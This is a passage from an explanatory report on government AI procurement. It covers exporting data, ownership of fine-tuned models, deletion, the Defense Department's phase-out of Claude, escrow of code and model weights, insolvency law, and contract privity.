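### What the buyer can take with it

Records are the easiest part to move if they arrive in a usable form. GSA's March draft required vendors to provide tools for exporting all government data in an open format that other software can read, such as JSON or XML. This covered the files staff had uploaded, their past conversations with the system and any custom knowledge base. The export also had to preserve the data's structure and the links between records so that another system could fully reconstruct them.

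The most important requirement is that exported records stay linked to one another. A folder of 50,000 letters is of little use to a caseworker if the export has lost the claim number that ties each letter to its file. An agency can test the vendor's export tool during the pilot by loading a sample export into an empty database and checking whether a few hundred complete cases can be rebuilt from it.

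An agency should confirm that its contract contains this reconstruction standard. The March draft let the parties revise the portability terms in each order. According to Pullin and colleagues, the June draft dropped that option and required the contracting officer's written authorisation for any adjustment.

Under the final clause, the vendor's background data includes proprietary content, reference materials and knowledge bases that existed before the contract or that the vendor developed independently of it. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that the government's rights in the system's output do not extend to this material. An agency that leaves the vendor of a legal research tool, for example, can keep the answers the tool drew from the vendor's library but loses access to the library itself.

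Prompts can count as government data or as the vendor's property. The March draft counted system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model, as government data if the vendor wrote them for the government. A consultancy that adapts its standard prompts could argue that the original wording was its own. The contract should settle this by listing the prompts the agency may keep, change and give to another vendor.

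| Item | What moves | What the buyer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Case files, conversations and logs | All of it, if the export keeps the links between records | Load the records and check them |
| Prompts | The text | Rewrite and retest them for the new model |
| Document search | The agency's own documents | Rebuild the index |
| Fine-tuning | The training examples, and perhaps the adjusted weights | Train and test a new model, or obtain the old base model |
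| Tests | The cases and their correct answers | Adapt the software, run the tests again and review the pass marks |
| The vendor's library and general software | Nothing, without a further licence | Find a substitute |

The document search needs rebuilding because it relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage. The search tool finds the closest match by comparing the numbers for a question with those for each document. Different embedding models produce different numbers for the same passage, so a new model's numbers cannot be compared with the old ones. The agency can make new embeddings as long as it has the original documents.

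An agency that changes vendors may need to rewrite its prompts, not just copy them. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), by Melanie Sclar and colleagues, found that small changes in format, such as spacing and punctuation, could change one model's accuracy on the same task by up to 76 percentage points. Formats that suited one model often didn't suit another. The effect may be smaller in current models, which are much more capable, but an agency should not assume that instructions refined over two years on one model will work equally well on its replacement.

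### Who owns a fine-tuned model

A fine-tuned model contains both the vendor's work and the agency's. GSA's March draft gave the government the fine-tuned version but not the base model. It also required the vendor to reserve such "custom developments" for the government's exclusive use and treat them as confidential. Pullin and colleagues report that the June draft still required vendors to assign custom developments to the government as soon as they created them. The final clause explicitly lists fine-tuned weights among the materials that a vendor must delete when the contract ends.

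Owning the trained model is useful to the agency even if it never runs the model again, because a vendor that has trained a model on thousands of benefit decisions then cannot sell it to an insurer or use it to win work from another government. But the agency may be unable to use the model without the vendor's base model.

A common method of fine-tuning shows why. Edward Hu and colleagues introduced it in *LoRA* (2021). A language model consists largely of grids of numbers. The method leaves each original grid, W, unchanged and learns two much smaller grids, B and A, whose product is the adjustment:

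W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. An agency that owns only B and A is like a reader who owns a list of corrections to a book but not the book. B and A fit one version of one base model and produce nothing sensible when combined with another.

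Other kinds of fine-tuning change all the weights and produce a complete model. A developer that guards its weights will not give the agency this file, because it contains the vendor's base model in slightly altered form. Developers that offer fine-tuning over a network usually keep the fine-tuned model on their own computers.

An agency can leave a vendor more easily if it chooses an open-weight base model, because it can then run the fine-tuned model anywhere. If the base model is proprietary but the agency hosts it, the agency can negotiate a licence that continues for a fixed period after the support contract ends. In every case, the agency should collect the training examples, the correct answers and the training settings, so that another vendor can fine-tune a different model for the same task.

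An agency can also train the replacement on the old system's answers, once staff have removed the mistakes. However, developers' standard terms often forbid customers to use outputs to build a competing model. GSA's drafts gave the government ownership of outputs, and the final clause overrides conflicting vendor terms. Even so, an agency that plans to train on outputs should get express permission, because the vendor might otherwise object in the middle of the move.

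### Handing over knowledge and testing the replacement

The vendor's staff know things about the system that aren't recorded in the exported files. For example, an engineer may have found that the system misreads one regional office's forms and fixed the problem by adding a line to a prompt, but nobody else knows what the line is for. If the new vendor leaves it out, the system will misread those forms again. A knowledge transfer clause should require the vendor to keep a list of such problems and their fixes while the system is running, and to let the people who maintained the system answer the new vendor's questions.

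Vought suggests that agencies comparing bids look for good documentation, including records of the vendor's development decisions, programming languages and test procedures. The final GSA clause requires vendors to provide guidance and documentation where compliance depends on the model's configuration. Neither guarantees that a competitor's engineers could take over the system. The agency could test this by asking one of its own staff to rebuild a small function from the documents alone.

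Testing the replacement then takes much of the time. The agency needs its own test cases and should not leave its only copy of them in the old vendor's tools. GSA's March draft treated the government's benchmarks as government data, so an agency could have reused them freely on a competitor's system.

Suppose the agency runs 1,000 recent files through both systems, and the systems disagree on 120. If an experienced caseworker needs 15 minutes to settle each disagreement, the review takes 30 hours. This review will miss cases where both systems make the same mistake, so the agency should also include files whose correct outcomes it already knows. If the new system does badly, the engineers change the prompts and the agency tests it again, preferably on new files.

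A federal agency also needs an authorisation to operate before it puts a new AI system into service. An official reviews the system's security and accepts the remaining risk, a process that can take months. An agency that has already obtained this authorisation for a fallback model can switch much faster than one that starts after giving the vendor notice.

### Deletion and its certification

Deletion should be the last step in leaving a vendor, but the default in the GSA AI clause could trigger it too soon. Zava reports that the final clause requires the vendor to permanently delete government data and custom developments at closeout, including "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches". The duty also covers copies, backups and derivatives, and it applies unless the government directs otherwise in writing. The vendor must document the deletion in writing.

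Before the contract ends, the agency should direct the vendor in writing to keep everything until a named official confirms that the agency has received the materials and loaded them successfully. Without that direction, the agency may lose a model it owns. The export tools in GSA's March draft covered government data and content, but the draft did not expressly require one for fine-tuned weights, so a vendor could comply with the deletion duty by erasing the only copy.

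Officials also have to consider appeals, public records law and open investigations. If a claimant can challenge a decision for a year, the agency needs the logs and the model version for at least that long. If the vendor is investigating an incident when the contract ends, deleting everything immediately could destroy the evidence.

Zava recommends agreeing on the form of the deletion record before signing and making sure it lists fine-tuned weights and indexes as well as uploaded files. A useful record would also name each company that held a copy and give the dates when the data was deleted and when the last backup expires. Even a detailed record doesn't prove the data was deleted, because the agency cannot search the vendor's computers, but it gives the agency grounds for a claim if the data turns up later.

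Deleting data cannot easily undo training on it. If the vendor wrongly used case files to improve a model it sells to all its customers, erasing the files does not remove what the model's weights retain from them. The ban on training with government data therefore has to prevent this misuse while the contract runs.

### Removing Claude from US defence systems

President Trump's order of 27 February 2026 gave the Department of Defense six months to phase out Claude, after the department's dispute with Anthropic over permitted uses. This is a rare public example of how long it takes to leave an AI vendor.

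In June, Emil Michael, by then the department's chief technology officer, said the move to other providers was roughly two-thirds complete, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. The department and its contractors had until 29 September to remove all Anthropic software from their networks. This deadline was 214 days after the president's order, about a month later than the original six-month deadline.

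Michael's figure allows a rough estimate of how much the department would have done in a shorter period. June ran from 94 to 123 days after the order. At a steady pace, the department would have completed between 16% and 21% of the work in 30 days and between 49% and 64% in 90 days, and would have finished between the middle of July and the end of August.

The estimate may be too optimistic. Organisations often move their simplest systems first, so the last third could take more than a third of the time. Michael did not define what he was counting, which might have been users, contracts or pieces of software. He had also argued for cutting ties with Anthropic, so he had reason to report good progress. He said staff were installing OpenAI's and Google's models across classified networks with minimal disruption. MeriTalk's report on the court's judgment at the end of August still cited the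 June figure, which does not show that the department met its deadline.

The court case may also have slowed the work, because a preliminary injunction had restrained the government's measures against Anthropic since March. The department continued with the move anyway, and the final judgment left it free to choose another vendor lawfully.

In some respects, the department had an easier exit than many agencies would. Anthropic could not switch off the Claude Gov models already on the department's systems, so staff could keep using them while they installed replacements, and competing developers wanted the work. An agency with a vendor-hosted system depends on the old vendor to keep it running, and may have no competing product ready. But the department is enormous, and a small agency with one chatbot should need much less time.

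A 90-day assistance period might be enough for a single tool with few connections to other systems, if the agency has already tested and authorised a replacement. It looks too short for a model that many programs depend on. For such a model, an agency could ask for six months of continued service, with the right to extend it for another six and to stop paying early if the move goes well. Thirty days would be enough to export records, but hardly enough to rewrite prompts, retrain a model and check the results.

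M-25-22 does not cover AI bought for national security systems, so agencies buying it have to take particular care to negotiate these terms. The department's contractors faced the same deadline, so a prime contractor's exit plan should also cover the AI in its own tools.

### Who pays

The cost of leaving includes the old vendor's help, the new vendor's work and a period when the agency pays for both systems. Suppose the old and new systems each cost $50,000 a month. Running both for three months adds $150,000. If staff time, new prompts and fresh training cost another $250,000, the move costs $400,000 before the old vendor charges for its help.

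Who pays for the transition usually depends on why the contract ended. Under FAR 52.237-3, the government reimburses the contractor's reasonable transition costs and adds a share of profit. If an agency terminates a commercial contract for its own convenience, it also pays for the work done so far and for reasonable charges that result from the termination. This is fair to a vendor that has done nothing wrong, but an agency leaving for a better product should budget for payments to both the old vendor and the new one.

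Under GSA's March draft, a vendor owed "reasonable decommissioning costs" if the agency terminated for cause because the system broke the rules on unbiased output. Industry wanted a limit, and under the June draft, contracting officers were to set one in advance. Will reports that the final clause caps the vendor's liability at 25% of the affected task or delivery order.

For a $1 million order, the vendor would owe at most $250,000, so the agency in the example would have to pay at least $150,000 itself. If the agency had bought the same system through four separate orders of $250,000 and terminated only one, the cap would be $62,500. The March draft did not define decommissioning either. The term clearly covers removing the old system, but a vendor could argue that it does not cover training the replacement. An agency should define the term in its order to include data transfer, testing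 and running both systems in parallel, and should check which breaches trigger the liability.

Until 12 January 2027, cloud providers in the EU may charge customers for switching, but only up to the costs directly linked to it. From that date, they may not charge for switching at all. The ban does not cover ordinary service fees or penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early, so a vendor could recover some of the lost income through a high penalty. It also exempts services that the provider has largely custom-built for one customer and does not sell widely, which could include a purpose-built benefits system.

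Under the British template, the buyer pays for exit help at rates set in the exit plan, and owes no more than the plan's estimate unless the parties change the work. Other public buyers could copy this, because a vendor that quotes for exit help while bidding still has competitors. Once it has received notice, it is the only company that can do the work.

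## Deposits of source code and model weights

A bankrupt vendor cannot help an agency move to another system, even if the exit plan requires it to. Software buyers have long used escrow to guard against this. Escrow can work well for a small AI system that a vendor built for one public buyer, but it is much harder to arrange for the largest models, because few buyers could run the weights and developers have strong reasons not to hand them over.

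### How software escrow works

Customers usually receive software in a form that machines can run, without the source code that programmers wrote. They can keep using it after the vendor closes but cannot easily repair it. Lewis Silkin's *Software escrow why bother and what about SaaS and escrow* describes escrow as a separate agreement between the developer, the customer and a neutral agent. The developer deposits the source code with the agent, who releases it to the customer if an agreed trigger occurs, commonly insolvency or a failure to provide support.

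The deposit has to be recent. Under the standard English agreements that the law firm Pinsent Masons describes, the software owner has 30 days to deposit its code with the escrow agent NCC. Escrow London's *Single Beneficiary SaaS Escrow Agreement Template* allows 20 business days and requires another deposit after each new release. Without these later deposits, the escrow agent could be holding a three-year-old program that no longer works with the agency's database.

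Somebody must also verify that the deposit is complete. An integrity test checks that the files are present and readable. In a full verification, the escrow agent tries to build a working program from them. Escrow London performs only the tests the parties have agreed to, so a buyer that doesn't ask for a full verification may discover a missing file only after the vendor has gone.

A buyer that has the code still needs a licence to run, change and repair the software, and to let contractors do so, since few agencies have the programmers to do it themselves.

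A buyer of hosted software has never had a running copy, so source code alone is not enough. Escrow London's template therefore provides for a virtual server in the agent's data centre or with a cloud company. The North American version, *SaaS Escrow Single Beneficiary Agreement Template*, lists the vendor's own public cloud accounts in a schedule.

A vendor can deposit only what it has the right to copy. In 2005 North Carolina began to require makers of voting machines to put their source code in escrow. Diebold, then a leading manufacturer, objected that it could not deposit other companies' code, such as Microsoft's Windows. It withdrew from the state after a court declined to exempt it. A consultancy that rents its AI model from another company has the same problem, because it cannot deposit the model, which performs most of the system's tasks.

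### What a model deposit must contain

Some escrow agents already sell escrow services for AI. Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow*, which describes the company's own service, lists model weights, training data and prompt libraries as assets that standard escrow agreements don't typically address. An agency would need at least nine things to run a language model that behaves the way its staff are used to.

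| Item | What it does | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold what the model learned in training | Nothing runs |
| Inference code | Uses the weights to turn a question into an answer | Engineers have to reconstruct the program from a file of numbers |
| Tokenizer | Splits text into the numbered pieces the model works with | The numbers stand for the wrong pieces of text, and the model produces nonsense |
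| System prompts | Give the model its standing instructions | The model ignores the agency's rules or answers in a format other software rejects |
| Retrieval data | Supplies current regulations and case documents | The model relies on what it learned in training, which may be out of date |
| Safety filters | Block harmful or confidential output | Staff and claimants see output that the vendor used to stop |
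| Fine-tuned layers | Adapt the base model to the agency's work | The model loses what it learned from the agency's cases |
| Test sets | Provide cases with known answers | Nobody can show that the rebuilt system is as good as the old one |
| Run instructions | Record the hardware, software versions and settings | Engineers may spend weeks finding a combination that works |

Engineers would notice within minutes if a tokenizer were missing from the deposit. Missing filters or retrieval data are more dangerous because the system still seems to work. For example, a benefits tool without this year's regulations will still write fluent letters, but some will state the wrong amounts.

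Neither of the main public texts on buying AI requires such a deposit. Vought's memorandum M-25-22 does not mention escrow, although its instruction to keep the necessary components available gives agencies a reason to ask for it. The European Commission's high-risk clauses do not provide for escrow or a handover of weights, but they cover some of the instructions for running the system. The supplier must describe the hardware the system is intended to run on, the computing resources it needs, its expected lifetime and its maintenance.

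Two optional terms in the Commission's clauses would also help a buyer that keeps a system after the contract ends. One requires the supplier to provide the information the buyer needs to manage the system's risks on its own. The other lets the buyer, or another company, use the supplier's data sets to develop the system further. A buyer that adds escrow should include both terms.

To verify an AI deposit, the agent or an independent laboratory should start the system on clean computers with no connection to the vendor. This exposes hidden dependencies, such as a licence key that the program checks over the internet. The tester can then run the deposited system and the live one on the same old case files, as an agency would before accepting a new model. The tester should compare the systems' decisions rather than their wording, which will often differ because language models usually choose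 words partly at random.

The tester also needs to know that the deposited weights are the ones in use, and can check this by comparing the cryptographic hashes of the two files. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing a single number in the file changes the code. If the hashes match, the files are the same. When the vendor hosts the system, though, the agency has to trust the vendor to report the hash of the live weights honestly.

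### Running a model and repairing it

An agency with the first nine items can run the model and correct some faults by changing the prompts, filters or retrieval documents. It can fine-tune the model if it also has suitable examples and the training settings. Retraining the base model is far harder. The deposit would have to be as complete as the release of a fully open model, with the training code and data sets as well as the weights.

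Even a complete deposit would not make retraining affordable. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter (one of the numbers in the weights) for each token of training text. Training a model with a trillion parameters on ten trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × 10²⁵ operations. A server with eight accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, might perform 3.2 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so it would need nearly 600 years. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, but even if a model used one in twenty, the same server would need about 30 years.

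Running the model takes much less computing power but a lot of memory. Suppose the trillion parameters take up one byte each:

1,000,000,000,000 × 1 byte = 1,000 GB

Eight accelerators with 141 GB of memory each have 1,128 GB in total, which leaves 128 GB after the model's weights are loaded. The software uses some of that, and most of the rest is working memory, where the model stores information about every token it is reading or writing. If each token takes 0.4 MB, a plausible figure for a large model of conventional design, a case file of 100,000 tokens needs 40 GB. The server could therefore handle at most three such files at once.

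At two bytes per parameter, the weights take 2,000 GB and need a second server. At half a byte, they take 500 GB and leave plenty of room on one server, but compressing a model this much can make its answers worse, so the agency would have to test it again.

Staff would probably cost more than the machines. If renting an accelerator costs $4 an hour, a server with eight of them costs about $280,000 a year, and a backup server brings this to about $560,000. Covering all 168 hours of the week takes at least five engineers, since each works about 40 hours and takes holidays. At $200,000 each, they add $1 million. The total of $1.56 million a year is 2.6 times what the agency would pay for a vendor-hosted system at $50,000 a month.

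These costs are much lower for smaller models. A fraud detector with a billion parameters takes up 2 GB at two bytes per parameter and can run on an ordinary office computer with a good graphics card. Several agencies could also share the servers and engineers for a large model, although they would all need that capacity at once if the developer failed.

### Release conditions

A release condition has to be easy to prove. The collapse of Builder.ai, a British start-up that built apps for customers, shows how a condition can fail. Bloomberg's *Microsoft-Backed Builder.ai Set for Bankruptcy After Cash Seized* (2025) reported that Viola Credit, which had lent the company $50 million, seized $37 million from its accounts and left it with $5 million. In a letter quoted in Silicon Canals' *UK's Builder.ai collapses*, the company put the sum at over $40 million and blamed the lenders for "effectively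 shutting down our ability to operate".

The company filed for bankruptcy in the United States. Two months later it still had not appointed administrators in Britain, according to BusinessCloud (2025), so about 200 former British staff lacked the case number they needed to claim state redundancy support. An escrow agreement that released code only on "the appointment of an administrator" in England could have left a customer waiting for the code. The release condition should cover formal insolvency of the vendor or its parent in any country, and also the end of the service itself, such as an outage of five consecutive days recorded by the agency's own monitoring.

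A vendor may also sell its software to a company that doesn't want the escrow duty. techUK (2024), the British technology trade association, lists among an escrow agent's typical conditions one that gives the customer the deposit if the new owner does not agree within 60 days to offer similar protection without a significant increase in cost. A sale may also make release unnecessary. When the digital health company Babylon collapsed in 2023, eMed took over its British business, and GP at Hand, the online NHS practice that business supported, kept running.

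The usual release conditions are harder to apply to model retirement. One condition in techUK's list covers a vendor that stops licensing or maintaining the software "in material breach" of the licence. A developer whose terms let it retire a model on 60 days' notice does not breach the licence by doing so. A buyer that wants the old weights in that case has to name retirement as a release condition, which the developer will probably refuse while it still sells a successor.

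Even a good release condition can lead to a dispute. Escrow agents are reluctant to judge whether a vendor has broken a contract, so agreements often give the vendor time to object and send any disagreement to an arbitrator or a court. Suppose the benefits agency asks for a release, the vendor objects on the fourteenth day, the arbitration takes 90 days and the agency needs another 30 to set up the machines. If caseworkers could decide only 400 of the 2,000 claims that arrive each day, 214,400 claims would be waiting when the model started work after 134 days. A replacement that another vendor installed in 30 days would by then have been working for more than three months.

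The agreement can shorten this by letting the agent release the deposit on a senior official's signed statement, before any dispute is settled. The vendor will want protection against a false statement, such as compensation and a requirement that the buyer run the model in a secured environment until the arbitrator decides. This is a reasonable exchange for a purpose-built system. A developer of the most capable models is unlikely to accept it, because no later award could recover leaked weights.

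### Insolvency law in the United States

In American bankruptcy, a trustee may reject a contract that neither side has finished performing. In *Lubrizol v. Richmond Metal Finishers* (1985), a federal appeals court held that a licensee lost its right to use a technology when the bankrupt licensor rejected the licence. Congress responded in 1988 by adding section 365(n) to the Bankruptcy Code.

Section 365(n) lets the licensee either treat the licence as terminated or keep its rights to the intellectual property, "including a right to enforce any exclusivity provision", according to the statutory text in Cooley's *Section 365(n) of the United States Bankruptcy Code* (2008). A licensee that keeps its rights must continue to pay royalties. It also keeps its rights under any supplementary agreement, a term that should cover escrow agreements, according to the same law firm's *Protecting IP Rights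 From A Licensor's Bankruptcy* (2009).

Before the trustee decides, section 365(n) lets the licensee demand in writing that the trustee either perform the contract or hand over the intellectual property. The licensee may also obtain it from someone else, such as an escrow agent, if its agreement provides for this. This helps with the automatic stay, which stops creditors from seizing a company's property once it files for bankruptcy. Westermeier and Warden (2010), two lawyers at Pillsbury, say that obtaining escrowed material "may be an exception" to the stay. An unsure escrow agent may still refuse to release the material without a court order.

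After rejection, the law does not require the vendor to provide maintenance, training, new releases or indemnities, as the law firm Finnegan points out, so a licensee with the source code may still be unable to support the software. An AI buyer's model would slowly fall out of date, and the buyer might also have to keep paying the full price. In *In re Prize Frize* (1994), an appeals court treated all of a licensee's fees as royalties, although the licensor no longer had to perform its other duties. A buyer should therefore price the licence separately from hosting and support.

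*Bankruptcy of supplier*, from Virginia's state technology agency (VITA), gives public buyers drafting advice based on section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code. It recommends stating that the licences count as "intellectual property" under the Code and that the escrow agreement is a supplement to the licence. It also recommends giving the state a "present right" to use, repair and adapt the software from the first day, even while the escrow agent holds the source code. A licensee keeps only the rights it had when the bankruptcy began, so a licence that starts when the code is released might come too late.

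This advice may not be enough for a vendor-hosted AI system. Section 365(n) protects licensees, but a court could decide that an agency that only sends questions to the vendor's computers has bought a service rather than a license. The agency would then have a claim for damages, which bankrupt companies seldom pay in full. A court would also have to decide how to classify model weights. They probably qualify as trade secrets if the vendor keeps them secret, but whether copyright protects them is unsettled.

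Courts have given little guidance on section 365(n). Skadden (2010) found "surprisingly few published decisions" from the section's first 20 years, all of which predate modern language models.

When a vendor has built its product on someone else's model, the bankruptcy estate may not include the model. Lowenstein Sandler, another law firm, explains that such a vendor holds only a limited licence to use AI that a third party operates. Section 365(n) cannot give the vendor's customers more rights than the vendor had. If the customers have the vendor's prompts and code, they may be able to buy access to the model directly from its developer.

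### Insolvency law in England

English law has no equivalent of section 365(n). A liquidator, who winds up a failed company, can disclaim an unprofitable contract under section 178 of the Insolvency Act 1986. The disclaimer ends the company's duties, and anyone who loses by it can claim as a creditor. It should affect other people's rights only as far as needed to free the company, but it isn't clear how well a software licence would survive. An administrator, who tries to rescue the company or its business, can stop providing the service, and a customer usually needs the court's permission to sue.

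A release from escrow is in some ways simpler in the United Kingdom than in the United States. The agent already has a copy, so the customer takes nothing from the vendor's premises. The restrictions on ending contracts that Parliament introduced in 2020 apply to an insolvent company's suppliers, so they do not prevent its customers from relying on an insolvency clause.

The anti-deprivation rule is a bigger concern. It invalidates terms that take property from a company at its creditors' expense because it has become insolvent. In *Belmont Park v BNY* (2011), the UK Supreme Court confined the rule to arrangements that deliberately evade insolvency law and upheld a complex commercial bargain made in good faith. An ordinary escrow agreement should pass this test, because the vendor still owns the software and can sell it. A clause transferring ownership of the weights to the buyer on insolvency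 would be riskier. English buyers therefore have the same reason as Virginia to take a non-exclusive licence from the start.

### Frontier models in government hands

No frontier developer is publicly known to have deposited its weights with an escrow agent for a public buyer. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. But the promise gives customers no right to the weights, and it could lapse if the company closed, which is when a customer would most need them.

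Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico has something close to a deposit that it can already use. OpenAI agreed in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* to install one of its reasoning models on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer. By August 2025, OpenAI's o3 model was running there on a classified network for researchers from the nuclear weapons laboratories (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

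Keating (2026) reports in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* that an OpenAI representative brought the weights in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security. A laboratory official, excerpted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, says he "was surprised how fast people became dependent on it". The laboratory can run its copy without waiting for a release condition to be met, though it may need OpenAI's continued permission. Few other public bodies own a supercomputer or can protect one so well.

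### The risk of theft

The main objection to depositing weights is that they could be stolen. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) identified 38 ways to attack model weights. A thief who copied a frontier model would have something that cost a fortune to train. They could also remove its safeguards and use it to attack computers or commit other crimes. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) points out that nobody can decommission a model once its weights have leaked.

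Each additional copy increases the risk of theft. If each deposit independently had a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, 20 deposits would have an 18% chance of at least one theft (1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 0.18). Buyers could reduce this risk by sharing one deposit. The objection is much weaker for a small purpose-built model, such as one that forecasts parking in a city, because few criminals would want to steal it.

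Governments may share the developers' concern. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* in October that the Trump administration had not published its framework for AI models, and that it was unclear whether the framework ruled out sharing models with foreign governments. A European or Australian buyer could negotiate a deposit with an American developer and then find that the escrow agent is not allowed to release it. Keeping the deposit in the buyer's own country would help only if the developer could lawfully send it there.

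### Encrypted deposits

A developer can encrypt the weights before depositing them and give the key to someone other than the escrow agent. It can also split the key. Adi Shamir described a standard method in 1979. To require any three of five holders, the developer picks a random curve of the form

y = k + ax + bx²

where k is the key, and gives each holder one point on it. Three points fix the curve and so reveal k. Two points fit a different curve for every possible key, so two dishonest holders learn nothing. (In practice the arithmetic uses whole numbers that wrap round at a large prime.) The holders might be the agency, the developer, the escrow agent, a court officer and a national cyber security centre.

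Splitting the key adds little to the cost, but the agency should rehearse combining the pieces. If three holders lose their pieces, nobody can open the deposit. The protection also ends once the deposit is released, because the computer needs the decrypted weights to run the model.

Researchers have also proposed ways to protect weights after release. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", in which special chips encrypt the weights during training and nobody can use the model elsewhere until an oversight body grants a key. This is meant to slow the deployment of dangerous models, but an escrow agent could hold such a key for a buyer. Other schemes alter the weights so that a customer can run the model without seeing the originals. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025) warns that current schemes of this kind lack a formal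 security foundation, so a developer would be unwise to rely on one to protect its most valuable model.

### Standby hosting, buyer-hosted copies and open weights

Standby hosting deals with the theft objection more directly, because nobody has to make a new copy of the model. Many developers already run their models on a large cloud provider's computers. Such a developer can authorise the provider in advance to keep the model running for named public buyers, perhaps for six months, if the developer fails. The provider also has the machines and engineers that the agency lacks.

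The agency should have the right to pay the cloud provider directly, because a vendor whose lenders have emptied its accounts will soon stop paying for its servers. Reserving one server would cost about $280,000 a year at the prices above. The agency could save that money by relying on whatever capacity is available, but other customers might want it at the same time. The provider can keep the model running but probably cannot repair it, and must obey the same government orders as the developer.

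Keeping a copy on the buyer's own machines gives the most certain access, but the buyer pays the full running cost from the first day. The copy is as attractive to thieves as a deposited one, and it is more exposed because the weights are in use on a working computer. This arrangement suits defence and intelligence agencies, which already guard secret systems, much better than it suits a housing department.

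An open-weight fallback is the easiest to arrange. The agency can, without anyone's help, download a published model's weights, store them with its prompts and test cases, and periodically check that they work together. M-25-22 also lets agencies favour bidders that offer open-source licences to their models. The fallback may be weaker than the model it replaces, so the agency should decide which tasks the fallback can handle and leave the rest to caseworkers.

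New open-weight models may become harder to get. Dille (2026) reports in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged American lawmakers in December 2026 to preserve access to them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a developer cannot revoke published weights. An agency would therefore keep any copy it had already stored, though its government could still forbid the agency to use it.

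| Arrangement | Extra copy of the vendor's weights | Cost in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary escrow | Yes | The agent's fees, then $1.56 million a year after release | Disputes, and a long wait before the model runs |
| Encrypted escrow with a split key | Yes, but unreadable until release | As for ordinary escrow, plus the key holders' time | Lost keys, and no protection after release |
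| Standby hosting | None | About $280,000 a year for one reserved server | Depends on the developer's consent and the cloud provider |
| Buyer-hosted copy | Yes | $1.56 million a year from the start | The buyer has to guard and run it |
| Open-weight fallback | None | Storage and regular tests, then the cost of running a model that may be smaller | Its answers may be worse |

Asking a frontier developer for its model weights will often be unrealistic, and the Open Contracting Partnership warns that unrealistic demands can prolong contract negotiations or make them fail. An agency whose consultancy rents such a model can still ask the consultancy to deposit everything it built itself: the prompts, connecting software, filters and test cases. The escrow agent can then test the deposit twice a year by running it with an open-weight model in place of the rented one. At $4 an hour for each accelerator,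 a full day of testing on an eight-accelerator server costs $768.

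## Which companies the clauses bind

An audit right or a stop clause is useful only if the company that can carry it out has agreed to it. In many purchases, that company is the developer, which has no contract with the public buyer.

Under the rule of privity of contract, a contract generally binds only the parties who made it. Suppose a benefits agency hires a consultancy, the consultancy rents a model through a cloud platform, and the platform has its own agreement with the developer. Three contracts connect the agency to the developer, but the agency is a party only to the first. If the developer retires the model at short notice, it might not have breached its contract with the platform. The agency can complain to the consultancy and the consultancy to the platform, but each complaint depends on the wording of a different contract.

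The rule is stricter about duties than about rights. In England, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets an outsider enforce a term if the contract says so, or if the term appears to benefit the outsider, unless the parties intended otherwise. American courts also let an outsider enforce a promise that the parties intended for the outsider's benefit. The consultancy could therefore negotiate a contract with the platform that gives the agency its own rights, though standard commercial terms usually exclude them. Two companies cannot, however, impose a duty on a third that has not accepted it.

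### Reaching the developer

A flowdown term requires the prime contractor to put the agency's terms into its contracts with its suppliers, who pass them on to theirs. The consultancy would have to get the platform to promise incident notices, and the platform would have to get the same promise from the developer. Each company owes its promise to its own customer, so the agency still depends on the consultancy to enforce the terms. If a company refuses the terms, they bind neither that company nor the suppliers below it.

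The agency can instead make the prime contractor answerable for everything its suppliers do. The agency then has one company to hold responsible and doesn't need to work out who caused a failure. The prime contractor also has a strong reason to choose careful suppliers. But if the prime contractor is a consultancy, making it liable doesn't enable it to do what only the developer can do, such as restore an old version of the model.

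In a direct undertaking, the developer makes promises to the agency itself. The English case *Shanklin Pier v Detel Products* (1951) shows that such a promise can be binding even when someone else buys the product. A paint maker assured the owners of a pier that its paint would last at least seven years, so they told their contractor to buy it. The paint lasted about three months. The court held that the maker's assurance was a separate contract with the owners, who had given something in return by specifying the paint.

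A developer that promises an agency six months' notice before retiring a model, in order to be chosen, might be in the same position. The agency should still get the promise in writing. A two-page letter could cover the few things that only the developer can provide, such as notice of retirements and serious faults, preserved logs, and continued access if the prime contractor fails.

A precedence term settles which document prevails when several conflict. An AI system often comes with a negotiated contract, a standard licence and a web page of terms that an employee accepts by clicking. GSA's drafts placed its AI clause in the "schedule of supplies/services", the highest rank in the agency's standard order of precedence. This puts the clause above the contractor's own commercial terms, according to *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) by the Coalition for Common Sense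 in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the federal government. If the contractor's terms let it train models on customers' data and the clause forbids this, the clause prevails.

However, the precedence term binds only the parties to that contract. It does not change the consultancy's agreement with the platform, so if the two contracts conflict, the consultancy may have to break one of them. The Coalition complained that the June draft created duties that a contractor "may have no contractual authority to fulfill".

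### Three versions of the GSA clause

GSA combined these methods differently in each version of its clause. The March version made the prime contractor responsible for "the Service Provider's adherence to this clause", whether or not the service provider was a subcontractor. Many of the duties began "The Contractor and Service Provider must", although a service provider, by definition, had not signed the contract. JD Supra's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* says the draft departs from GSA's roughly decade-long effort to match commercial software terms.

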